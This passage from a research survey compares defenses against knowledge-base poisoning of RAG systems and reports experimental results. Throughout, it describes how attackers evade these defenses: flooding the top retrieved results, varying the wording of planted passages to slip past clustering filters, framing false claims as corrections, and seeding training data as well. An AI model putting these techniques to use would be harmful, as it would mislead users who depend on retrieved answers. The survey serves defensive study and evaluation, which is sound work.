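HotpotQA is the strictest test of the three datasets, because nearly every planted passage reached the model. On Natural Questions, five planted passages made up only 48% of the top five retrieved passages. TrustRAG's attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions was 9% with one planted passage and 2% with five, at accuracies of 82% and 83%. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the ASR was 6% with one planted passage and 3% with five, at accuracies of 84% and 81%.

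TrustRAG also did well against accidental errors. On questions paired with Reddit posts containing real factual mistakes, it raised accuracy from 27% to 72% and cut the share of misled answers from 44% to 12%.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret than the ASR figures. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, the model had almost no genuine evidence to read, yet TrustRAG answered 67% of questions correctly, compared with 38% for the same model closed-book. Retrieval cannot account for the difference, but the scoring may account for some of it. With one planted passage and no defense, accuracy and ASR add up to 108%, so some answers must have counted as both right and wrong. Such scoring would favor longer answers. The low ASR is more convincing because this kind of scoring tends to overstate attack success.

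### Which stage does the work

Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of TrustRAG one at a time and measured ASR again with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of TrustRAG | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18% | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| Without clustering | 34% | 56% | 18% | 39% |
| Without the remembered text | 32% | 6% | 34% | 3% |
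| Without the final judgment of trust | 32% | 5% | 21% | 2% |
| Clustering filter only | 47% | 6% | 50% | 6% |

Against five similar passages, clustering provides nearly all the protection, and removing the remembered text makes almost no difference. Against a single passage, clustering alone leaves ASR at about 50%, and the second stage provides most of the protection. *EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed in its own experiments that clustering is effective against five planted PoisonedRAG passages, with that stage alone holding ASR between 0% and 5% across three models and three datasets.

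The version without clustering is the best evidence on whether memory helps when voting fails. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, it cut ASR from 99% to 56%, compared with 89% for RobustRAG and 41% for Astute RAG, which also has no clustering filter. Memory prevented many attacks that would have succeeded against a vote, but agreeing passages still overrode it about half the time.

TrustRAG's low attack success rate (ASR) with several planted passages therefore depends on those passages looking alike. Zhou and colleagues tested this by generating passages that varied in content, logic and style. With Mistral-Nemo-12B on HotpotQA, filtering cut the original passages' share of the top five retrieved passages from 99% to 1%, but cut the varied passages' share only from 88% to 50%. ASR rose from 4% with the original passages to 18% with the varied ones.

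The researchers argue that attackers face a trade-off, because passages varied enough to pass the filter are less effective at misleading the model. Variety also made passages harder to retrieve on Natural Questions, where they took up only 29% of the top five before filtering and ASR was 8%. This was much less of a problem on HotpotQA, where the varied passages were still easy to retrieve.

### Tests by other researchers

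Dahal and Xiong adapted TrustRAG to Llama-3-8B and tested it against one planted passage on HotpotQA. Scored by string matching, the defense showed no benefit because it seemed to prevent 20 successful attacks and cause 20 new ones. When they read all 40 pairs of answers, they found that 16 of the preventions were real, but only six of the new successes were. In the other 14 apparent new successes, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's target answer while questioning or rejecting it.

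With five planted passages, their adapted TrustRAG also did much better than an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method. On the 79 HotpotQA questions where the judging model gave a clear verdict for both defenses, it classified 10% of TrustRAG's answers as endorsing the target, compared with 71% of the keyword method's.

The effect on ordinary questions is less clear. Without an attack, the judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions, compared with 80 for the undefended model. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether the defense preserves accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests of coordinated attacks, adding the memory stage to the clustering stage lowered accuracy without an attack from 30% to 22%. The model they used could answer few of the questions from memory.

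In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested Astute RAG on documents that contradict one another. On FaithEval, where each question has one right answer, Llama-3.3-70B scored 27% both from memory and with ordinary RAG, and 37% with Astute RAG, so even a weak memory helped sort out bad documents. But when the researchers raised the number of documents supporting a false answer from one to three, Astute RAG's accuracy fell by 46%, as much as ordinary RAG's.

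Choosing one group of passages can also leave out correct answers when a question has several, for instance because two people share a name. On such questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 15% with Astute RAG and 52% with ordinary RAG. The scoring required every correct answer.

Yao and colleagues argue that memory-based defenses defeat the purpose of retrieval and bring in the model's biases, so they tested only TrustRAG's clustering stage. Their objection is strong against a rule that always favors memory over retrieved text, but weaker against a system that weighs both. Astute RAG, which does weigh both, beat memory alone and ordinary RAG on all four of its datasets when run with Claude, including PopQA, where the model's own knowledge was poorest.

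### Four assumptions

Both designs rely on the same four assumptions about memory. Each assumption enters at a particular step, and a particular attack can remove it.

| Assumption | Where it enters Astute RAG | Where it enters TrustRAG | Attack that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has an answer | Writing passages from memory | Writing the short remembered text | Choosing questions the model cannot answer |
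| That answer is right more often than the planted one | Picking the most reliable group | The final judgment of whom to trust | Choosing questions on which the model is wrong or out of date |
| A false claim visibly conflicts with it | Grouping passages that agree | Dropping passages that conflict | Planting a near-prior falsehood |
| Memory is independent of the retrieved text | Treating agreement between memory and a page as confirmation | Treating agreement with memory as a sign that a page is reliable | Planting the claim in training data as well |

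TrustRAG's clustering filter works only if planted passages resemble one another more than legitimate ones do. It doesn't depend on the assumptions above because it never consults the model's memory.

These defenses depend on the model having an answer of its own. When Wang, Wan and colleagues capped Astute RAG at one remembered passage per question, Claude wrote 0.69 on average, so it wrote nothing for about 31% of questions. For those questions, the later steps can only compare retrieved passages with one another, and an attacker who controls most of them can defeat the defense. A small model is likely to have less knowledge to contribute. With five planted passages per question on MS-MARCO, attacks on TrustRAG succeeded 23% of the time with a Llama model of one billion parameters and 4% with one of 70 billion.

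The model's remembered answer is right more often than a planted one, but it can be wrong. If the model has wrongly learned that the Varnholt Bridge opened in 1913, a genuine page that gives 1931 conflicts with its memory just as a planted page giving 1958 does. Both designs could reject the genuine page. An attacker who knows of the error could also plant pages that give 1913, which would match the model's memory.

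These defenses can also fail when the model remembers the correct answer. Astute RAG considers how many passages agree, so an attacker can add more passages that support the false answer. Both methods leave the final decision to the model's judgment, so an attacker can write a passage that presents 1958 as a correction of an outdated date. This attack requires neither a majority of passages nor a gap in the model's knowledge. It exploits the defense's need to allow for genuine corrections.

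Astute RAG can resolve a conflict between a false claim and the model's memory only if the grouping step detects it. If the model recalls 1931 and a planted page gives 1933, the model may treat the two dates as compatible, perhaps because one could be the completion date and the other the date of the opening ceremony. Astute RAG would then condense both into one text, which could contain the false date, labeled as supported by the model's memory. The final step would have no competing answer to choose.

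**These defenses assume that the model's memory is independent of the retrieved text.** In the Oscar example, one page and one remembered passage were enough for 100% confidence. That inference is sound only if the model did not learn the answer from that page or a copy of it. Developers train models largely on web text, so memory and the retrieved page can share an error even without an attacker. An attacker who plants the same claim in the training data and the retrieved page can make the two copies look like independent confirmation.

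## Experiments that fill the results with agreeing passages

Voting defenses depend on useful honest passages outnumbering planted ones among the few that the model reads. An attacker who adds only five documents to a collection of millions can still defeat this condition, because a search returns the documents that best match the question and the attacker writes documents to match it.

### How a few documents take over the top-k

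A passage enters the top ten for a question if it matches the question better than the tenth-best passage already in the collection. Suppose an online encyclopedia has one article on the Varnholt Bridge and a few passing mentions elsewhere. Adding a million articles on other subjects would not make it harder to enter the top ten for a question about the bridge. According to *Coverage Is Not Containment*, the number of passages an attacker needs therefore depends on k, the number of passages retrieved, and not on the size of the collection. About ten short passages are enough to take over a top ten.

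The experiments behind that estimate used a collection of 100,000 documents. Ten simulated documents, which existed only as lists of numbers, filled 9.9 of the top ten places on average. Ten ordinary texts that combined the words of the question with a made-up claim filled all ten. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then repeated the claim for 88% of the targeted questions. It had no honest passage to weigh against the claim, so we can't infer much from this figure about how it would respond to mixed evidence. PoisonedRAG nearly filled the top five on Natural Questions, although its five passages for each question made up only about two millionths of the collection.

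In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that filled only part of the results list. For one question at a time, they planted five documents in two small collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, making up 0.10% and 0.14% of their documents, respectively. On average, the planted documents took about five of the top ten places in SciFact and between 3.6 and 4.3 in NFCorpus, depending on the search method. Relevant documents often still appeared in the top ten. With a search that combined two ranking methods, at least one did so for 55% of SciFact questions, down from 66% without the attack.

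Each of these planted documents contained the whole question, but an attacker normally has to guess how people will phrase it. A rough guess can be enough. For 162 longer SciFact questions, Sung and colleagues gave the planted documents only two random words from each question, about a fifth of its searchable words. At least one planted document still reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions, and with four words, at least one did so for 89.5%. These tests measured only retrieval, so they do not show how often a model would have repeated a false claim.

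### Three planted passages competing for five places

Li and colleagues tested how such concentration affects voting. They attacked 1,000 questions from Natural Questions under each of four random seeds, for a total of 4,000 cases. For each question, Qwen2.5-7B proposed a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short encyclopedia-style passages that supported it in different words. The researchers added these passages to 50 honest candidates from a keyword search. Contriever, a widely used encoder, ranked them all and kept the top five. Qwen2.5-7B then gave a short answer based on those five.

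At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases. All three did in 52.9%, giving the attacker a majority of the retrieved passages.

Exposure-conditional ASR was 57.6% without a defense and 51.2% with voting rules modeled on RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. Voting also lowered clean accuracy by about a third, from 32.8% to 21.6%. Under attack, the system answered 15.8% of questions correctly without voting and 14.9% with it.

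The average combines cases with very different ASRs, which the table separates by the number of planted passages among the five. The voting figures come from the main experiment, and the undefended figures come from a separate controlled test.

| Planted passages among the five | No defense | Voting rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | not applicable |
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

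Against one planted passage, the vote seems to prevent about half of the successful attacks. Against three it prevents none.

The cases behind the voting figures differ in more than the number of planted passages. All three planted passages are most likely to get into the results when few honest passages compete with them, and those questions may be harder to begin with. Li and colleagues designed the controlled test to remove this problem. They took between 510 and 530 questions per seed, kept each question and its honest evidence the same, and varied only the number of planted passages. ASR still rose with each added passage, although most of the rise came from the first. With no planted passages, the model still gave the attacker's answer to 6.4% of questions. The same model had proposed the wrong answers, so some of these answers were probably mistakes it would have made anyway.

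### Why two of five can be enough

The vote did little against two planted passages out of five, even though they were a minority. If one passage is planted, any two of the other four can outnumber it by giving the right answer. If two are planted, all three of the others must give the right answer for that answer to win outright.

Honest passages rarely agree so completely. For the bridge question, one might give the opening date as 1931, another might lead the model to answer 1928, the year construction began, and the third might mention no date. Two planted pages giving 1958 would then form the largest group. In Li and colleagues' data, even without an attack, the vote among five clean passages produced the right answer to only 21.6% of questions.

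Li and colleagues measure how often an attack falls outside the certified guarantees of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which they do not dispute. With three planted passages and five places in the results, the attack usually fell outside those guarantees.

### A simplified vote and small models

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG have identical scores here because the experiment reduces both to the same rule. The model gives one short answer per passage. The experiment's version of RobustRAG picks the most common answer. Its version of ReliabilityRAG links any two passages whose answers differ and looks for the largest set without links, which is the largest group with the same answer. The two rules gave the same result on every question.

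The 51.2% is a result for a plain vote over short answers, and the full methods do more than that. Still, Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency when they tested RobustRAG's keyword method with Llama-3.1-8B. On Natural Questions, the ASR rose from 27% with one planted passage per question to 46%, 63%, 75% and 83% with two, three, four and five.

Li and colleagues tested only small models. Without a defense, the ASR was 52.8% for both Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The vote lowered it to 47.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR was slightly higher with the vote (75.1%) than without a defense (73.5%). A larger model might extract answers from honest passages more reliably, which would strengthen the honest side of a vote, but it might also extract the planted answer more reliably. The experiment cannot show which effect would be greater.

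### TrustRAG in the same test

TrustRAG looks for planted passages that resemble one another, so it should handle three passages with the same claim better than a vote does, and it did. Its clustering stage alone lowered ASR to 31.3% and kept clean accuracy at 29.9%, close to the undefended 32.8%. Adding the memory stage lowered ASR to 27.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 21.7%. On HotpotQA, clustering alone cut ASR from 73.5% to 42.9%.

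These results are far weaker than those in the TrustRAG paper, where Zhou and colleagues measured an ASR of 1% for the complete defense and 3% for clustering alone, with three planted passages per question on Natural Questions. Two differences between the experiments may explain much of the gap.

TrustRAG keeps a suspicious cluster if its passages share too little wording, and Li and colleagues' passages made the same claim in different words. Also, only one or two of the three passages reached the model in about 44% of the exposed cases, so TrustRAG had a smaller group to detect.

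The experiments also differed in how much the models already knew. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 70% of Zhou and colleagues' questions from memory, while Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 15.5% of Li and colleagues', which left the memory check with fewer correct answers to use.

Filters that remove near-duplicates or favor variety barely affected the attack. Li and colleagues propose a detector, CoordGuard, that instead looks for groups of passages close both to one another and to the question.

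### When flooding is harder

The main setup helps the attacker somewhat because the planted passages skip the keyword search. When Li and colleagues put them into the full searchable collection, the share of questions with a retrieved majority fell from 52.9% to 19.9%. Exposure fell much less, to 76.6%, so the search often retrieved one or two planted passages but not all three.

Voting became somewhat more useful as a result. It lowered exposure-conditional ASR from 51.3% without a defense to 41.7%, but its clean accuracy was still only 21.6%. Multiplying the exposure rate by the exposure-conditional ASR gives an undefended ASR of about 39% over all targeted questions, compared with 54% in the main setup.

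An attacker could exceed the 19.9% majority rate, because Li and colleagues did not optimize these passages for search. Sung and colleagues used documents that repeated the question. Under keyword search alone, these documents took five of the top ten places in SciFact and 4.3 in NFCorpus.

Better ranking also weakens the attack. Li and colleagues replaced Contriever with a cross-encoder, which reads the question and a passage together instead of turning each into numbers separately. Without a defense, the attack success rate fell from 55.8% to 47.0%.

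Using more passages especially helps the vote, because three planted passages are a small minority of 20. In a single-seed test with k = 20, RobustRAG's rule had an ASR of 20.5%, compared with 51.7% for the undefended model. The longer list barely helped the undefended model, and its clean accuracy in that run was 20.4%, below the 32.8% it reached with five passages in the main experiment.

An attacker can also plant more passages when the system retrieves more, but a few may be enough against an undefended model. Munir and colleagues retrieved 50 passages for each question from Natural Questions. Without a defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% with one planted passage, 47% with two and 66% with five. In a smaller test on 25 questions, planting six to 20 passages gave rates of 48% to 56%, so the extra passages brought no clear gain.

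### The benchmark with more honest evidence

Popular questions may have many pages that answer them directly, which should make flooding harder. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this as part of a comparison of 13 attacks and seven defenses. Seven of the attacks aim at a chosen wrong answer, and the other six try to make the system refuse to answer. The standard system used GPT-4o-mini and read the top five passages. The researchers then expanded each dataset by adding five or 30 correct texts for every targeted question. These are the success rates of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG:

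| Dataset | Original | Five correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |

The other attacks also became much weaker. One that makes each passage persuasive on its own weakened less, but its success rate on Natural Questions still fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

The added texts heavily favor the defender. GPT-4o-mini wrote each one to support the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues placed the targeted question at the start, as PoisonedRAG does to make planted passages rank well. The operator of a real system does not know which questions an attacker will choose, and honest authors rarely write 30 pages around the exact wording of one question. The experiment supports the view that plentiful, direct evidence protects a question, but it does not show how many real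 questions have that much evidence.

The 62% attack success rate on the original Natural Questions is lower than PoisonedRAG's 97%, partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote weak planted passages. The rate was 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the passages and GPT-4o-mini still answered the questions.

The benchmark also helps explain TrustRAG's strong results. On the original Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 58% of the time against Astute RAG, 31% against RobustRAG and only 5% against TrustRAG. But Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that its filter often removed every retrieved passage, even when none of them were poisoned. TrustRAG's accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 82% for the undefended system without an attack. On most of the other datasets, the gap was more than 20 points.

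### When planted passages far outnumber the rest

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) studied more extreme flooding in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*. They planted one to six times as many passages as there were unpoisoned ones and assumed that the search would return all of them. Each question from Natural Questions came with five unpoisoned passages, one that contained the answer and four that were only loosely related, so a ratio of four means 20 planted passages and one useful one.

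At that ratio, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the attacker's answer to 89% of questions without a defense and 69% with RobustRAG. The rate was 24% with Discern-and-Answer, which trains a model to spot conflicts between passages, and 2% with RAGDefender, the defense that Kim and colleagues propose.

RobustRAG already failed with equal numbers of planted and unpoisoned passages. On MS-MARCO, GPT-4o with RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 78% of questions with five of each. However, only one of the five unpoisoned passages contained the correct answer.

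RAGDefender can survive a retrieved majority because it does not assume that the larger group is honest. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works in four steps:

1. It sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by similarity.
2. It finds the five most prominent words across all the passages and counts how many passages contain more than half of them.
3. If most passages do, it takes the size of the larger cluster as its estimate of how many are planted. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller one.
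4. It lists the pairs of passages that are most alike, ranks passages by how often and how strongly they feature in those pairs, and removes as many as it estimated in step 3.

For questions that combine several sources, it instead makes the estimate by counting passages that are unusually similar to the rest. None of this needs a language model, so the defense took about 0.8 seconds per question, compared with 9.6 for RobustRAG.

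Adding passages weakens defenses that rely on voting, but it also gives a similarity filter more near-copies to find. In the test with 20 planted passages, RAGDefender detected 94% of them. With GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, the attack success rate (ASR) against RAGDefender rose only from 2% to 8% as the ratio went from one to six. But with LLaMA-7B on HotpotQA, ASR rose from 8% at a ratio of one to 82% at a ratio of 100. Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary monitoring would probably detect flooding on that scale.

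The defense also worked less well in some systems. In a RAG design called BlendedRAG, with LLaMA-7B and a ratio of six, it only reduced average ASR over three datasets from 90% to 62%.

These tests don't measure how often RAGDefender would delete honest passages that agree, which matters for everyday use. If ten honest pages say that the bridge opened in 1931, they share words and resemble one another, just as planted pages do, so RAGDefender could mistake them for an attack. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack fell by 2% with Gemini and not at all with the other models, but their questions came with only one or two passages that contained the answer, so an honest consensus could hardly arise. Removing groups of similar passages did damage honest evidence in Li and colleagues' experiments, where CoordGuard's most aggressive setting lowered accuracy without an attack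 from 32.8% to 19.2%.

Kim and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about RAGDefender. At a ratio of two on MS-MARCO, an attacker who made the planted passages less similar to one another succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% without a defense. The success rate was 12% for swapping in synonyms, 8% for rewriting the sentences, and 13% for a mixture of these methods. Another attacker planted several groups of passages, each with a different wrong answer, at a ratio of ten on Natural Questions. RAGDefender reduced that attack's success rate from 99% to 18%.

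All of these defenses against flooding work only if planted passages are more alike than honest ones. On MS-MARCO, Kim and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. *GuardRAG* (2026), a later defense that also removes suspicious clusters, relies on the same difference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that planted passages must cluster, and they leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

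## Experiments that make planted passages look independent

RAGDefender and TrustRAG's clustering stage treat repetition among the passages retrieved for one question as a sign of attack. An attacker can respond by wording each passage differently while keeping the claim the same.

### Removing copies and tight groups

The simplest filter deletes passages that share most of their words with each other. A stronger filter compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so it can also catch paraphrases.

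*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the second idea to a whole collection before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbors and keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above average. It then deletes every group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. Across six collections, it missed 5.7% of the documents planted by the black-box version of PoisonedRAG and wrongly flagged 1.9% of legitimate ones. On HotpotQA, deleting the flagged documents cut ASR from 97% to 6%.

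On Natural Questions, an error rate of about 2% still removes roughly 48,000 of 2.68 million passages. Jin and colleagues found that this barely affected answers, because other passages usually held the same information. That is less likely for an obscure subject like the Varnholt Bridge, which may have only three similar pages about it.

CleanBase missed far more planted passages when they were less alike. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG tunes each passage to the retriever separately, which makes the passages less similar as a side effect. CleanBase missed 34% of them on average and 73% on Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers can largely evade CleanBase by planting fewer or less similar passages, but found that this made the attack less successful.

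Planted documents can even be less repetitive than human writing. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies documents that all argue one side of a debate. None of its 588 planted documents had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with another (the maximum is 1), but six of the 1,478 human-written documents did, including two empty entries. A near-duplicate filter with that threshold would have deleted only human-written documents.

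### Six passages with one claim

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measures how much varied wording helps an attacker. "Sybils" are fake identities controlled by one party, and "polymorphic" sybils look different from one another. Each attack is a group of six passages that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to support the same wrong answer in different words. Qwen2.5-72B rejected any group in which three or more passages supported only the right answer, which left 2,982 groups for questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

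The benchmark measures word overlap as the number of distinct words two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Within the groups, this averaged 0.32 and never exceeded 0.60. For 500 of the questions, Lee and Kim also made groups of near-identical copies and ran both kinds through several filters:

| Filter | Groups of copies caught | Varied groups caught | Pairs of legitimate same-topic passages flagged |
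|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The first row follows almost directly from how Lee and Kim built the groups, since they had already discarded passages with more overlap than the filter's threshold. The embedding results are more informative. A threshold of 0.95 still caught most of the varied groups, so the different wording did not hide their shared meaning.

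The 1.8% error rate is for a single pair of passages, but ten passages form 45 pairs. If the errors were independent, a list of ten honest passages on one topic would contain at least one flagged pair about 56% of the time.

### Four outcomes instead of one

Lee and Kim classify each answer as the correct answer, the target answer, an abstention, or another wrong answer. ASR counts only target answers.

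To test how a model handles conflicting evidence, they fixed the ten passages it read: six planted ones, two that supported the correct answer and two fillers. Qwen2.5-72B then answered the 500 questions as follows:

| Planted passages | Correct | Target answer | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

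Varied wording made the target answer more than five times as common. The model may give more weight to sources that seem independent, or six different texts may give the attacker more chances to include a convincing one than six copies of the same text. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also used only one model and compared varied passages with the most repetitive attack possible, whereas PoisonedRAG's passages fall between the two.

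The copies also did much more damage than their 4.0% ASR suggests, because the model failed to give the correct answer to 84% of the questions.

Lee and Kim then ran the attack through an ordinary search, in which about four planted passages reached the top ten on average. They tested five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, all older than today's leading models. Abstentions and wrong answers other than the target answer made up 47% to 66% of the output, and ASR counts neither. The same two categories made up 52% to 71% without any planted passages, so the attack did not cause most of these failures. Their share fell under attack because the models gave the target answer to some questions they would have failed anyway.

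Following individual questions gives a clearer picture of the harm. The next table covers only questions that each model answered correctly without an attack, and gives the outcome when the model read the fixed set of ten passages:

| Model | Still correct | Target answer | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.5% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 10.1% |
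| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 26.2% | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B had about the same attack success rate, but Qwen2.5-72B abstained almost twice as often, and GPT-OSS-120B gave wrong answers the attacker had not chosen more than twice as often. Those answers can still mislead users, whereas an abstention is a nuisance.

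Some of this difference comes from the scoring. GPT-OSS-120B ran out of space before finishing its response on 14% to 23% of questions, and the benchmark counts these as wrong answers. The benchmark also requires an exact match. When one of the researchers reviewed 250 "other wrong answers" given without an attack, 15% contained the correct answer.

### Whether variety weakens the attack

Zhou and colleagues, who designed TrustRAG, argued that passages that differ enough to escape a similarity filter would also be less persuasive. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that avoids most of this loss of persuasiveness.

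The attack uses five passages planned as a set. Each has its own style and gives its own reason for the wrong answer, and any two can share only a limited amount of wording. One passage casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer instead of adding another argument for the wrong answer. A separate model checks that each passage still supports the wrong answer by itself.

Chen and colleagues compared this with PoisonedRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, using the same writing model and five planted passages for each attack. They counted a success only if the answer contained the target and not the right answer. These are black-box success rates, averaged over three small open models:

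| Defense | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% |
| Astute RAG | 48% | 63% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% |

Variety made the attack more than ten times as successful against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, which both use clustering, without weakening it on the undefended system. The advantage was smaller on Natural Questions, where the new attack's average success rate was 61%, compared with 54% for PoisonedRAG, and it did worse than PoisonedRAG in nine of 27 combinations of model and defense.

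To isolate the effect of wording, Chen and colleagues also ran the attack without its limit on shared wording. The percentage of retrieved planted passages that survived the clustering filter fell from 90% to 43%, and average ASR against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 44% to 27%. ASR without a defense stayed at 93% to 95%. The attack exploits TrustRAG's rule of keeping clusters whose passages share little wording.

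RAGuard's result probably has a different cause. It mainly looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability and for passages that match the question suspiciously well, so variety among the passages should matter less. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) had tested RAGuard against passages reworded by GPT-4 and by people, and found that it remained highly effective. Rewording finished passages seems to be a much weaker test than planning new ones.

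RAGDefender failed against both attacks, although Kim and colleagues had found it effective even when planted passages outnumbered the others. Their tests always included some unpoisoned passages. In these experiments, the attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five, so any passages the filter kept were probably planted too.

Planted evidence was also harder for *GuardRAG* to isolate when split up. Its tests included one attack whose five passages formed two distinct groups, of three and two, and another designed with full knowledge of the defense.

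### CoordGuard

Li and colleagues designed CoordGuard for planted passages that are worded differently from one another. They reason that an attacker can vary the wording, but each passage must still match the question well enough to be retrieved, and all of them must support the same claim. The passages should therefore lie close to the question and to one another.

CoordGuard examines the five retrieved passages as follows:

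1. It measures the similarity S(i, j) of each pair of passages, and the similarity s(i) of each passage to the question.
2. It gives each pair the weight W(i, j) = S(i, j) × min(s(i), s(j)). If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the question, the weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both had a similarity of 0.8 to the question, it would be 0.72. A pair therefore scores highly only if both passages are relevant.
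3. It links the pairs whose weight is well above the median for that question. The cutoff is one median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical weight lies from the median.
4. Passages connected by links form a group. The system scores each group by multiplying its average internal similarity, its average similarity to the question and the logarithm of one plus its size.
5. It removes the highest-scoring group before the model reads anything.

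In its strictest mode, CoordGuard removes a group of passages whenever one exists. The cutoff is relative to the same five passages being checked, so some pair nearly always stands out, even when none were planted. This mode removed passages for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of unattacked ones, taking out about half of the five each time.

A second mode removes the group only if its score is unusually high. The operator runs the system on questions known to be free of poison and sets the threshold so that, for example, 80% of their scores fall below it. This requires no example attacks, but the operator must repeat it whenever the collection or retriever changes.

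On Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| System | Clean accuracy | Exposure-conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| CoordGuard with threshold, Contriever embeddings | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| CoordGuard always filtering, Contriever embeddings | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| CoordGuard always filtering, e5 embeddings | 19.2% | 16.7% |

The model scored 15.5% without any documents, so retrieval added 17.3 points. The last version kept only 3.7 of those points. The version with a threshold kept nearly all of them but stopped fewer attacks.

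How much filtering lowers accuracy depends on how the genuine evidence is distributed. In 80% of the cases where filtering lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, CoordGuard had removed every passage that supported the right answer. On HotpotQA, where questions draw on several articles, always filtering cut the attack success rate from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

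Unlike a vote, CoordGuard is weakest against a single planted passage, which has no other planted passage to form a group with. In the controlled test that varied only the number of planted passages, ASR with always filtering was 21.3% with one, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Which passages are removed also matters, since removing the same number at random left ASR at 46.9%.

Blocking the target answer often did not restore the correct one. Among questions where the undefended model gave the target answer, always applying the filter led to the correct answer for 21% and to a different wrong answer for 61%. When Li and colleagues replaced the removed passages with lower-ranked ones, which they had arranged to contain no poison, the share of correct answers rose to 40%. When they forced the refill to put the removed passages back, the target answer returned for 76% of questions.

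### Attacks aimed at CoordGuard

Simple paraphrasing made the planted passages easier for CoordGuard to detect. Li and colleagues also tried four stronger attacks:

| Attack | ASR without a defense | ASR with CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with less coordination among them | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Passages selected for a low CoordGuard score | 58.8% | 21.9% |
| Passages selected for a low score and for misleading the model | 74% | 22.5% |
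| Passages that give conflicting reasons for the same claim | 67.8% | 14.4% |

The setups differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Without adaptation, ASR with always filtering was between 15% and 18% in comparable runs.

The last attack directly tests whether CoordGuard depends on agreement. One page might date the bridge's opening to 1958 because of a ministerial visit, and another because of a delayed steel delivery. These reasons do not support each other, yet the attack misled the undefended model more often than the ordinary attack, which had an ASR of 55.8%. It gained nothing against CoordGuard because every passage was still about the bridge and matched the question.

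To evade the version with a threshold, an attacker only needs to keep the score below that threshold. When the threshold was set to remove passages for about 5% of honest questions, selecting low-scoring passages reduced the share of attacks on which CoordGuard acted from 33% to 13%, and ASR rose to 50.5%. The scores of attacked and honest questions also overlap considerably. Across seven embedding models, a randomly chosen attacked question scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one only 66% to 74% of the time.

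All of these attackers generated candidate passages and picked the best, without optimizing their text against the complete system of retriever, filter and answering model. Li and colleagues leave full optimization to future work, so the success rates above are not upper limits.

### When the most coherent group is the attacker's

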